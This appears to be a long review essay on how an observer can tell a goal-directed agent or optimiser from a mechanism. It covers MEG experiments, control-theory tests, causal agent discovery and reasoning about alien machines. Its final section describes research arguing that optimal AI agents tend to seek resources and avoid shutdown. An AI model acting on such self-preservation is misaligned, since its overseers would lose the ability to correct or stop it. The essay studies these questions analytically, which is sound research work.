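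They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but most of the top row is a cliff, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it. In one experiment they extended the goal from one square to two, three and four, calculated the best policy for each goal size, and measured that policy's MEG. The scores are in natural units, as in the table for the triangle.

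| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual goal | Highest MEG found by searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The policy is the best possible in every row, but success is weaker evidence of trying when the goal is easier to reach, because more policies succeed. For the same reason, a larger target has a higher baseline probability and so a lower optimisation power. However, the score for the actual goal rises slightly between three squares and four.

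The scores from the search barely fall. Even with a large goal, the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those squares. An observer who didn't know the goal would therefore think it was narrower than it is. When the goal is a single square, the search found nothing as good as the actual goal, so it presumably got stuck.

In another experiment, they made the agent choose at random some of the time. When it did so at one step in ten, its score for the goal it was pursuing fell to 2.4, although the highest score found by searching was still 26.1. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones under the model in MEG, whereas this agent was as likely to make a mistake beside a cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents make mistakes in this indiscriminate way, so their test would probably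 rate it more favourably. An observer has to assume something about how agents make mistakes, and a wrong assumption can hide most of the evidence for the right goal.

The most serious limit of MEG is that it depends on which variables the observer chooses. Every deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the variables and measuring goals that concern other things, such as the state of the world. But if the observer also leaves out the variables that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. A low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal in the chosen variables.

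Observers don't always have to find the final goal, because a system scores at least as highly for any set of variables through which all its influence on that goal must pass. But calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, to see how well a more or less competent agent would have done. The visitor can't send other makers to the alien planet to see what they would build. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues think deliberate interventions might solve this problem.

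### Whether goal-directedness is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their objections concern odd cases. If a grid contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse is behaving optimally. The same is true of a stone that is said to want cheese. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is optimal for reaching the black hole.

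MEG handles the missing cheese and the stone sensibly, as Rajcic and Søgaard largely concede, because it gives zero for anything the system can't affect. Zero is also reasonable for the black hole, since the mouse's movements provide no evidence that it wants to fall in. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how the observer sets up the model. A measure by Everitt and colleagues handles such cases differently. It first estimates what a system is capable of, then how much of that capability the system uses for a given goal.

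Their objection about precision is harder to answer, because an observer can always add another detail to a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may or may not accept buffalo cheese, or go for cheese it could only eat tomorrow. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and many matches would look the same either way. The CliffWorld search ran into this difficulty when it found a narrower goal than the agent's own. More experiments could rule out some of these possibilities, but the observer would still need a reason to stop adding details.

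They also object to treating an agent as though nobody else were acting. If two mice are in the grid and each can see which way the other goes, a mouse that turns away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and the other has to work out which. Each mouse's best move then depends on its guess about the other's reasoning. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but they require further assumptions, for example about whether the mice are competing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

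*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agency in general. Before calling something an agent, an observer must decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in judging whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper calls these four choices a reference frame and argues that they are arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this view because the view would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. It proposes sorting information processing into three ordered classes and holds that only systems capable of the highest class can have agency.

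The best reply to the sceptics is that a measure can be relative to stated hypotheses and still be useful. Two observers who agree on the devices, the goals and their weights will calculate the same odds from the same record, and those odds lead to predictions that can be tested. An observer can also average the forecasts from Orseau and colleagues' two hypotheses, without choosing between them or knowing whether the triangle is really an agent. The average gives any record at least half the probability that the better hypothesis gives it, so over a record of any length, the observer does at most one bit worse in total than someone who knew from the start which hypothesis would predict better.

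Rajcic and Søgaard hold a similar position. They accept that such measures may be useful, provided that researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures in suitable settings, but they deny that a high score reveals a hidden property of the system. Dennett's view doesn't require such a property, and Orseau and colleagues call their own definition of agency relative.

Accepting this reply means giving up any answer that holds for all observers. Speed is also relative to a frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. For descriptions, the only general rule is that changing the language changes their lengths by at most a constant. In the unrestricted agent-or-device test, that constant can be as large as the difference in length between the two descriptions that the observer hopes to measure.

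The visitor can avoid some of this dispute by asking whether anybody made the alien machine. The answer does not depend on a frame, although whether the makers count as agents may. If the visitor found a workshop with half-finished machines, observers with very different ideas about what a goal is would agree that somebody made it.

### Looking inside the system

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking for a goal directly inside the artificial systems that researchers can inspect would make the observer's choices matter less. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. Given enough networks for a fair test, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for anyone to identify it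 from the weights, though they allow that their classifiers may have been unsuitable. That seems quite possible, since running the networks on examples from both tasks would presumably reveal which task each had learned, so the weights must contain that information.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with a different question, how goal-directed a policy is. They compare the probability of getting the policy by two methods. One method picks a policy at random from all policies, and the other picks a random reward function and then finds a nearly optimal policy for it. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities. In small artificial environments with ten states, their classifiers could partly distinguish the two kinds of policy without knowing the reward. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, because policies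 that pursue a reward stay put less often than random ones.

For Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B, they replaced this comparison with an analogy. They trained some copies to predict only one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text, some to predict ten, and others to predict every token. Training on one token stands for a goal that is rarely rewarded, which calls for planning further ahead. A classifier learned to recognise these differences from the models' internal activity on one set of mathematics problems, and it also put the models in the right order on another set. This shows that training leaves detectable traces, but how much those traces have to do with goals depends on how good the analogy is.

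In a more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an explicit goal and looked for signs of that goal inside the model. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in grids of between 7 and 15 squares a side, and it could see the whole grid. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

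The model also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. An observer guessing from these runs might reasonably have thought that the model's goal was to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

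They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70–75% of the squares, but located the model and the goal only roughly. The researchers then checked whether each mistaken move would have been correct on the reconstructed grid. On average, 58% would have been, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the right goal with a wrong picture of where things were. However, some of those mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance, and the model's moves as a whole fitted the real grid slightly more often (87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%).

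Reading a map from a system doesn't show that the system uses it. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to move the goal or the model's own position. This changed its choice of moves only when they intervened in every layer at once, at either the tokens that represent the grid or the token just before the move. Changing single layers at the places where their probes had read the map had no effect.

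## What disturbing a system shows that its outcomes do not

In February 2014, a contributor to LessWrong asked whether anyone can detect an intelligence after the fact. An optimiser steers the world towards one of many possible futures, but once it has finished, only that future is left to examine. Could an observer with the full record of that world tell an optimiser from a random process without looking inside the optimiser or assuming that it has human-like goals?

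Net bits can be evidence against chance, but not against a mechanism such as the dent at square 7. It would help to know how reliable the process is, including what would have happened from a different start or if something had got in the way. A single run from one start, without obstacles, provides no data on either.

The observer can test the two explanations by filling the dent with putty. If the dent was responsible, the token should now land on square 7 about one night in 16, whereas an optimiser should still get it there nine nights in ten. Each return to square 7 therefore favours the optimiser by 14.4 to 1, and two in a row favour it by 207 to 1. The dent started out 32 times as probable as the optimiser, so after two returns in a row the optimiser is about 6.5 times as probable as the dent. This test does not rule out a magnet under the square, and the observer would have to turn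 the board over to check for one.

### Pinballs and drivers

Obstacles also help distinguish an intelligence from the pinball that a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared to Kasparov. Another commenter there considered what would happen if somebody raised the hole or put a barrier in front of it. The ball would roll to some other low point and stay there. But if a road had been closed, the friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport would presumably have turned round and tried another street.

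Getting past an obstacle doesn't prove that a system is intelligent, because rivers do it too. If a landslide blocks a valley, the water rises behind it, spills over the lowest point and carries on to the sea. But a third commenter pointed out that water won't climb a small hill to reach a deeper valley on the other side. A driver going to the airport, however, may first head away from it to reach the motorway. Somebody objected that superfluids, which flow without friction, do creep uphill, but the reply was that even a superfluid doesn't move to a higher energy state in order to reach a lower one later.

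The most informative obstacle is one that the system can get past only by first moving away from its goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't tell which obstacles are of this kind, so has to start by guessing.

### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers, an American theorist who applied control engineering to psychology, built an experimental method around such guesses. His *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) argues that living things control what they sense rather than what they do. For example, a driver in a crosswind constantly moves the wheel to keep the view of the road the same. Powers calls the value at which a system holds a sensed quantity its reference signal, and says "purpose" is another name for it. A thermostat's owner sets its reference signal from outside, but nobody can do that to an animal, so an observer has to infer the signal from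 the state the animal keeps restoring.

The test is easiest to follow with two rubber bands knotted together, a demonstration that Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, takes from Powers. An experimenter and a second player, the controller, each hook a finger through one end. The controller's task is to keep the knot above a dot on the table. Someone who didn't know this could discover it as follows:

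1. Guess a variable that the controller may be controlling, here the distance between the knot and the dot.
2. Work out what a disturbance would do to that variable if nobody opposed it. With the far end hooked over a peg, pulling the near end back by six inches moves the knot by three.
3. Apply the same disturbance with the controller in place, and compare.

If the controller is controlling the knot, it hardly moves, because the controller's finger pulls back as far as the experimenter's does.

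A simple linear model gives the size of the effect. Let i be the position of the knot, r the position that the controller wants, and d the displacement that the disturbance would cause by itself. The controller moves the knot by G times the remaining error, so that i = G(r − i) + d. Solving for i gives

i = (G r + d)/(1 + G)

which means that only 1/(1 + G) of the disturbance gets through. If G is 49, the knot moves by 0.06 inches instead of three. If G is zero, it moves by the full three inches and nobody is controlling it. The observer can therefore estimate how strongly the controller is acting by dividing the predicted movement by the actual one.

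Runkel points out that the test is better at ruling out control than at confirming it. If the knot moves exactly as far as physics predicts, nobody is controlling it. If it stays put, somebody may be controlling it, or there may be a simpler explanation, such as a nail through the knot. Even a finding of no control holds only for the conditions of the test, since a controller can't keep up with a disturbance that changes faster than they can react.

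Blocking the controller's view with a piece of cardboard also shows that the controller is responding to the knot, rather than copying the experimenter's hand in mirror image as a bystander would naturally think. Hiding the experimenter's hand makes no difference, but hiding the knot ruins the controller's performance. BluWiki's *Perceptual control theory/Demonstrations* describes another test, in which the experimenter keeps the usual hand still and pulls the knot aside with a string, and the controller's hand still moves.

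An observer can see very different things depending on which variable they watch. In one version of the game, the controller moves the knot slowly around the dot in a circle while the experimenter keeps pulling in all directions. A pen attached to the controller's finger would draw a meaningless scribble, even though the knot traces a circle.

### The coin game

In the rubber-band game, the experimenter has few variables to guess from. Powers's coin game, which Runkel also describes, makes guessing harder. The controller lays four coins on a table in a pattern they choose and writes the pattern down. The experimenter then moves coins. If a move breaks the pattern, the controller restores the pattern, and otherwise says "no error".

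Suppose the coins are American and lie in a rough line. From left to right they are a dime, a nickel, a penny and a quarter. The game might go like this:

| Experimenter's move | Controller's response | Hypothesis ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushes the penny out of the line | No error | The coins must form a straight line |
| Slides the dime closer to the nickel | No error | The gaps must stay the same |
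| Moves the dime to the right-hand end | Puts it back | The order doesn't matter |
| Swaps the nickel and the penny | Swaps them back | Only the dime's place matters |

The experimenter might now guess that the coins are in alphabetical order. The game continues until the experimenter is sure they can make three moves that the controller will correct and three that the controller won't. If each response were as unpredictable as a coin toss to someone who didn't know the pattern, that person would get all six right about once in 64 attempts.

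The experimenter begins without knowing the goal and finds it by elimination, as the visitor to the alien planet would like to do. Each response gives at most one bit of information, so four well-chosen moves could pick out one pattern from sixteen. But the experimenter can test only the patterns that come to mind, and Runkel says experimenters are often sure of a pattern that turns out to be completely wrong. They may have settled on a geometrical shape when the controller was ordering the coins by date. The game provides a goal prior of sorts, because both players are human and find similar patterns natural.

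Even an experimenter who plays perfectly may not find out what the controller wrote down. If the dates on the four coins happen to run from oldest to newest, the controller could be ordering them by date or by name, and rearranging these coins would not show which. To find out, the experimenter would have to bring in a penny with a different date. Other differences don't affect the game. If the experimenter calls a zigzag a Z and the controller calls it an N, both will still correct the same moves.

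### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) makes recovery from disturbance part of the definition of optimisation. He defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something perturbs it on the way. Unlike Yudkowsky, who scores the final configuration, Flint asks whether the system would still have reached it if somebody had interfered.

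One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the current guess mid-run, the program takes a different number of steps but arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if disturbed this way. Billiard balls in motion fail the definition because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails it, because a small push puts it in a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one.

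A ball in a valley passes this test. The basin is the whole valley and the target is the bottom, which the ball still reaches if someone moves it when it is halfway down. Flint accepts that the ball qualifies but calls it a weak case, because it recovers from so few kinds of disturbance. A barrier across the slope would stop it, and so would carving the ball into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. But the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since one changed bit in its memory might disable the robot or reverse its goal, so that it carries the ball to the top.

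Powers's test gives a different result for the ball. An observer predicting the effect of an unopposed push would naturally include gravity and expect the ball to roll back. It does, so by this test nothing is controlling it. The two approaches differ only because Powers's observer has already counted gravity as part of the background. This is another form of the problem of choosing a baseline. The choice is easy in a valley on Earth, but a visitor who didn't know the local physics could get it wrong.

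Flint also tests his definition on a bottle cap, an example that the AI researcher Daniel Filan credits to Abram Demski. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* uses it against definitions that call something an optimiser if its objective is met much better than it would be if the thing were absent or behaved at random. A cap makes water far more likely to stay in a bottle, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed. It doesn't count as an optimiser under Flint's definition, because the water starts in the bottle, so the basin is no larger than the target, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. It would look like any other cap until someone tried to take it off.

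Filan's other example is harder. If his liver stopped working, he would earn no money, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance. Flint replies that a person earning money is an optimising system, and that there may be no answer to which part does the optimising. Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that someone could recognise an optimiser without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

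*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later post by Filan, argues that comparing a system with its absence also misses some real optimisers. Suppose a second driver will take over if the first doesn't turn up. The passenger would reach the airport even without the first driver, although the first driver, when present, steers towards it the whole way. Removing a system is also a way of disturbing it, but it may reveal less than closing a road on the driver's route.

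A reviewer of Flint's essay on LessWrong complained that the definition adds little to the mathematical idea of an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends to move. The reviewer argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that reaches the target from every state in the basin will also reach it after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. This is mathematically correct, but disturbing a system gives an observer a practical way to start it from a new state without waiting for it to begin again.

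The reviewer's main objection was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. On this view, moving the ball tests too little, and the observer should change how the world works.

### Changing the consequences of actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues object that the agent-or-device test considers only what a system actually does, and so might mistake the rock for an agent.

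Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A clockwork mouse that always chooses right does equally well, so its success rate would never give it away. The two differ when an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese:

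| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Hungry mouse | Clockwork mouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Left | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Left | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Right | Right |

More experiments can reveal what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the cheese arrives regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice, because its position was only a means of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants to be on the right-hand square would go on adjusting. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice affect nothing. An agent should then stop responding to changes in the cheese, whereas something that merely reacts to cheese would presumably carry on.

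Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into a procedure and prove, under strong assumptions, that it correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. Every agent must respond in the best possible way to every change, and the experimenter must be able to alter how each variable depends on its causes. The agent must also be able to find out about the changes. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, without warning, a hungry mouse will go to the wrong side and appear to be clockwork. They therefore imagine putting the mouse in the same situation many times, so that it can learn from earlier episodes.

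A thermostat passes Powers's test, because if someone opens a window, the heating comes on and the temperature recovers. It fails the test of Kenton and colleagues. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from such a process. The alien machine may be like the thermostat, with all the adapting done by makers whom the visitor can't test.

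### Natural experiments in a single history

The observer in the 2014 question can't fill in dents or move cheese, because the history is over, but someone or something else may have done so while it was unfolding. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) describes an experiment whose record shows how this could work. A person watches three cursors drift from side to side on a screen and uses a single handle to hold one still. The handle moves all three, but the middle one moves in the opposite direction to the others. A computer adds a separate slow disturbance to each cursor and stores 250 readings of the handle's position during a run of about a minute.

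Someone who later receives the readings and the three disturbances can work out which cursor the person chose. Each cursor's position is its disturbance plus or minus the handle's position. If the person held the third cursor still, the handle must have cancelled the third disturbance, so the first cursor's position was its own disturbance minus the third. If the disturbances are unrelated and equally large, the first and middle cursors each have twice the variance they would have had if nobody had touched the handle. Only the controlled cursor varies less than it would have with the handle untouched.

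The record needs to include the disturbances, because without them a controlled cursor just hovers near the middle of the screen, much as an undisturbed one would. According to Powers, the handle's position typically has a correlation of about 0.995 with the disturbance to the controlled cursor, but only about 0.1 with the cursor itself. A researcher looking for what made the person move the handle would choose the disturbance, although the person never saw it.

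Ordinary histories also contain disturbances. A record of a steady 20°C all year in a house could equally have come from a deep cave. But if the record also shows that it was freezing outside for weeks and that the house loses heat quickly, something was opposing the cold. The observer must also check where the disturbances came from. In Powers's experiment, the computer generated them independently of the person. But if a cleaner knocks the token off square 7 every Friday and then puts it back, the record will show the token recovering from each knock. An observer who thought the knocks were accidents might credit the recovery to whatever moves the token at night.

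The answer to the 2014 question depends on how much the history repeats. An observer can apply Powers's test without disturbing the system if there are enough episodes with different starts or obstacles, and a record of those differences. If nothing in the history repeats, the observer has only the net bits.

The visitor to the alien planet could use natural experiments if there were enough machines. Suppose fifty stood on slopes of different steepness. Machines with legs of equal length would tilt with the ground. If every machine instead stood level because its downhill legs were longer, something had compensated for the slope fifty times. The visitor would still have to rule out simpler causes, such as the uphill legs sinking into soft ground. With only one machine, the visitor would have nothing to compare. Jamming a gear or sawing through a leg would test whether the machine corrects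 disturbances, not whether its makers did, and they may have left a million years ago.

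## Recognising solved sub-problems without the final goal

Even with a single machine and no makers left to test, the visitor can take the machine apart. Yudkowsky's answer to his own puzzle is that the visitor can recognise the problems its parts solve without knowing what the whole machine is for. Someone who finds a hinge on a beach may not know what it came from, but can see that it would let one thing swing while staying attached to another. People usually want a hinge as part of something else, and a great many projects need one.

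### Metal, gears and cables

Yudkowsky begins with the chrome and asks why humans started making things out of metal. Metal is hard and keeps its shape for a long time. An agent that wants the same thing today and tomorrow can often get it the same way on both days, so it has a use for tools that last. Making such tools is a sub-problem for anyone who wants to warm a city, grind flour or watch the stars for a century. An agent whose goals changed at every moment would not face it, because yesterday's tool would be no use today.

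Durability alone is weak evidence, because granite and iron meteorites are durable and form naturally. The visitor learns more when the durable material has a shape that something else depends on, as in the gears.

Gears transmit mechanical force from one place to another. Yudkowsky presumes that generating force on a large scale in one place and distributing it is more efficient than generating it wherever it is needed. If so, makers with very different goals will need to transmit force, almost regardless of what they use it for. They may also need to trade speed for torque (turning force), which gears can also do.

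Most toothed wheels put together at random would jam, miss each other or fly apart. For two ordinary gears to mesh, their teeth must have the same spacing, and their axles must be parallel and the right distance apart. Suppose a random pair meets each of the three conditions one time in a hundred. The pair then meshes one time in a million, or about 20 bits. A row of 24 gears has 23 meshing pairs, for a total of about 458 bits.

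This treats every wheel as an independent accident, which overstates the visitor's case. A natural process that made one toothed wheel might make thousands with the same teeth. If we don't count matching teeth as evidence, the total falls to about 306 bits.

The superconducting cables carry energy from where it is generated to where it is used without wasting any. The metal pipes in Arbital's version could do the same job for materials. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the makers might have wanted the circuit for its own sake, but that it was more likely a means to something else. The visitor's cables are also flexible, whereas the best-known high-temperature superconductors on Earth are brittle ceramics. A cable also has to connect the right places. If its two ends could lie at any of 1,000 points in the machine, and only one pair of points connects a generator to a motor,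 a random cable would make the connection about once in 500,000 attempts, which adds 19 bits.

The visitor named all these targets after seeing the machine, so the bits needed to specify a target must be subtracted from the evidence. But engineers on Earth were already writing about transmitting force and carrying current long before the visitor landed. If a handbook lists a thousand such problems, picking one takes about 10 bits, which leaves 296 of the 306 bits for the gears. The visitor walked past the irregular boulder that an alien sculptor had carved because no handbook had an entry for it.

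### A sum over goals

To estimate how likely an optimiser would be to produce a part, the visitor can multiply each goal's prior probability by the probability that pursuing it produces the part, then add up the results, as for the whole machine. Suppose the visitor can think of four goals the aliens might have had, considers them equally likely, and estimates how likely each is to lead to a superconducting cable. The numbers here are invented.

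| Goal | Prior probability | Probability of a cable, given the goal | Product | Probability of the goal after finding the cable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm a frozen lake | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 26% |
| Make diamonds | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 33% |
| Send a message to another star | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 39% |
| Leave a plain of moss undisturbed | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.380 | |

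An optimiser would therefore make a cable with probability 0.38, although no single goal had a probability above 0.25. If nature would produce such a cable one time in a billion, finding one favours an optimiser over natural processes by 380 million to 1, or 28.5 bits, even though the visitor still has little idea what the aliens wanted.

The individual goals can be as improbable as we like. The visitor could divide each one into a thousand versions, according to which lake the aliens would warm or which star they would signal to. Each version would then have a prior probability of one in 4,000, but the total would still be 0.38, because every version of a goal requires much the same cable.

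A more serious worry is that the aliens wanted something no human has thought of. Suppose the visitor gives the four goals only 1% between them and leaves 99% for unimaginable goals, none of which would lead to a cable. The probability of a cable given an optimiser drops to 0.0038. This weakens the evidence by 6.6 bits, but the cable still favours an optimiser by 3.8 million to 1. The visitor's list of alien goals can be incomplete, as long as the goals that lead to cables get a share of the prior that is large compared with the chance of a natural cable. The flat prior over all possible goals fails because it gives those goals far too small a share.

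A second part is handled the same way, except that the visitor should multiply the two parts' probabilities within each goal before adding across goals. Suppose the four goals would lead to gears with probabilities 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.01, and that the cable and the gears are independent for a given goal. The probability of finding both is then 0.165. Multiplying the overall probability of a cable by that of gears would give only 0.124, which is too low because goals that make one likely tend to make the other likely too. If nature would put meshed gears beside such a cable one time in a million, the gears add another 18.7 bits of evidence. They also make diamonds the most likely goal, at 45%. The parts are therefore some evidence about which goal there was, but much stronger evidence that there was one.

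### Nearer effects and distant aims

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* contains a formal counterpart to this reasoning. Its measure, MEG, is how much better an observer can predict a decision by supposing that it serves a goal. Let D be the decision, T a later target, and S a set of variables that carry all of the decision's influence on the target. More exactly, once the observer knows S, learning D gives no further information about T. Theorem 4.1 then states that

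MEG for S ≥ MEG for T

where each side is the highest score that any utility function over those variables can give. The decision therefore appears at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T.

The observer can always predict the agent at least as well by looking at S as by looking at the target. Any utility function over the target can be turned into one over S by giving each state of S the average utility that follows from it. An agent with this new utility function values all its options exactly as before, so the observer makes the same predictions.

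Suppose a mouse has four levers, three of which release identical pieces of cheese, and it always presses the second. An observer who assumes it wants cheese can rule out only the fourth lever, which improves on chance by log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits per press. An observer who assumes it wants the second lever down predicts every press, an improvement of 2 bits per press. The second observer has more evidence of a goal but may be wrong about which goal it is. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate aims "pseudo-terminal" because the behaviour doesn't distinguish them from things the agent wants for their own sake.

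The theorem depends on S carrying all of the influence. Suppose there are two levers, only one of which works each day, and a light shows the mouse which one. The mouse always presses the working lever, and each lever works half the time. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese improves predictions of its presses by 1 bit, but no fixed preference for one lever predicts them better than a coin toss, so the score for the levers alone is zero. The observer must include the state of the wiring in S as well as the lever pressed, because the mouse's choice also carries information about which lever works.

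An agent's actions today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, so an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed towards tomorrow. An observer doesn't have to wait for the final result, or even know how far off it is, if the description of tomorrow is complete enough.

The visitor is in a similar position. If the cable served the aliens' final aim only by delivering current, their choice of cable would look at least as purposeful with regard to current as with regard to that aim. If they also enjoyed the cable's colour, the visitor would have to consider its appearance as well as the current. The theorem therefore gives the visitor a reason to look for purposes in nearby effects when the distant effects are unknown.

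### How widely agents share sub-problems

In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that agents with different goals will want many of the same things. All computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. He expected advanced AI systems to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers took care to prevent it. He expected this even of a system whose only goal was to play good chess, since it couldn't win games if it were switched off.

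Even opposite goals can share sub-problems. A commenter on LessWrong described a form of chess in which each player tries to be checkmated. The first half looks much like ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position to force an opponent to do anything, including deliver checkmate. The visitor may not know whether the aliens wanted to melt a lake or freeze it, but a good cable could be useful for either.

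Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* applies Omohundro's kind of argument to extraterrestrial civilisations. Lane argues that we can know nothing about their ultimate goals but can expect them to preserve themselves and gather resources. He thinks an advanced civilisation would preserve itself by hiding from potential enemies. If he is right, a shared sub-problem could make the visitor's discovery less likely, because careful aliens wouldn't leave chrome machinery in plain sight. If only one civilisation in a thousand were that careless, the evidence would be 10 bits weaker.

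Yudkowsky doubts that all agents share the same sub-problems. He thinks agents with maximally disordered goals probably don't share them and are "mostly out of luck" anyway. He claims only that gears and cables would be useful to agents whose goals have some regularity.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that seems to go further. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a fixed reward every time it is there. They take a reward function and redistribute its rewards among the states in every possible way, then count how many of the resulting functions make a particular action optimal.

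For example, suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or a room with two squares, where it can stay on whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three places. One of the room's squares has the highest reward in four of them, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward enters the room in two-thirds of cases.

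The general proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, with different states in the same pattern. Swapping the rewards of the matching states turns every reward function that favours the smaller set of futures into one that favours the larger set. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger set as the smaller, provided that the agent has no other way to reach either set. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the bound for avoiding shutdown in one small environment from at least half of reward functions to at least three-quarters. It suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal to die immediately in the video game Pac-Man.

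An action can leave more options open and still be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could achieve from a state, across many reward functions. In one of their examples, the move that leads to more power is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals. The visitor should therefore ask how often aliens would build a part, rather than how much it would help them on average.

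### What the goals are about

This theorem is consistent with the earlier result that an agent provides no evidence of its existence if all preference orderings are equally likely, because that result also assumed a baseline in which every outcome is equally likely. If the baseline were instead a coin toss at the start between shutdown and the room, finding the agent in the room would favour an optimiser by 4 to 3, or 0.4 bits. Keeping options open is evidence of an optimiser only when it is less common under the baseline than among optimisers.

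The theorem doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's doubts about disordered goals either. Turner and colleagues allow any rewards, but each state keeps the same reward however often the agent returns to it. So they assume that goals don't change from moment to moment, which is one of the kinds of order Yudkowsky requires.

Turner later found that the result depends on what the agent's utility function is about. Consider an agent with two buttons. Pressing the left one first turns off a screen for good, and pressing the right one first keeps it on. The agent then presses a button twice more, and if the screen is on, each button brings up a different picture. Starting with the left button always leads to a blank screen, while starting with the right can lead to four different sequences of pictures. If the agent cares only about what it sees, and every ranking of the five possible sequences is equally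 likely, the right button is the better start in four cases out of five.

Suppose instead that the agent also cares about which buttons it presses. After turning off the screen, it can still press the dead buttons in four orders, so each first press now leads to four possible histories. The right button is the better first press only half the time, so the agent no longer tends to keep the screen on.

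Aliens who cared about the exact sequence of their own movements might therefore have no use for a cable, unless making one was part of that sequence. To expect shared sub-problems, the visitor has to assign a reasonable prior probability to the aliens having goals about the state of the world, which is an assumption about them, though it seems a modest one.

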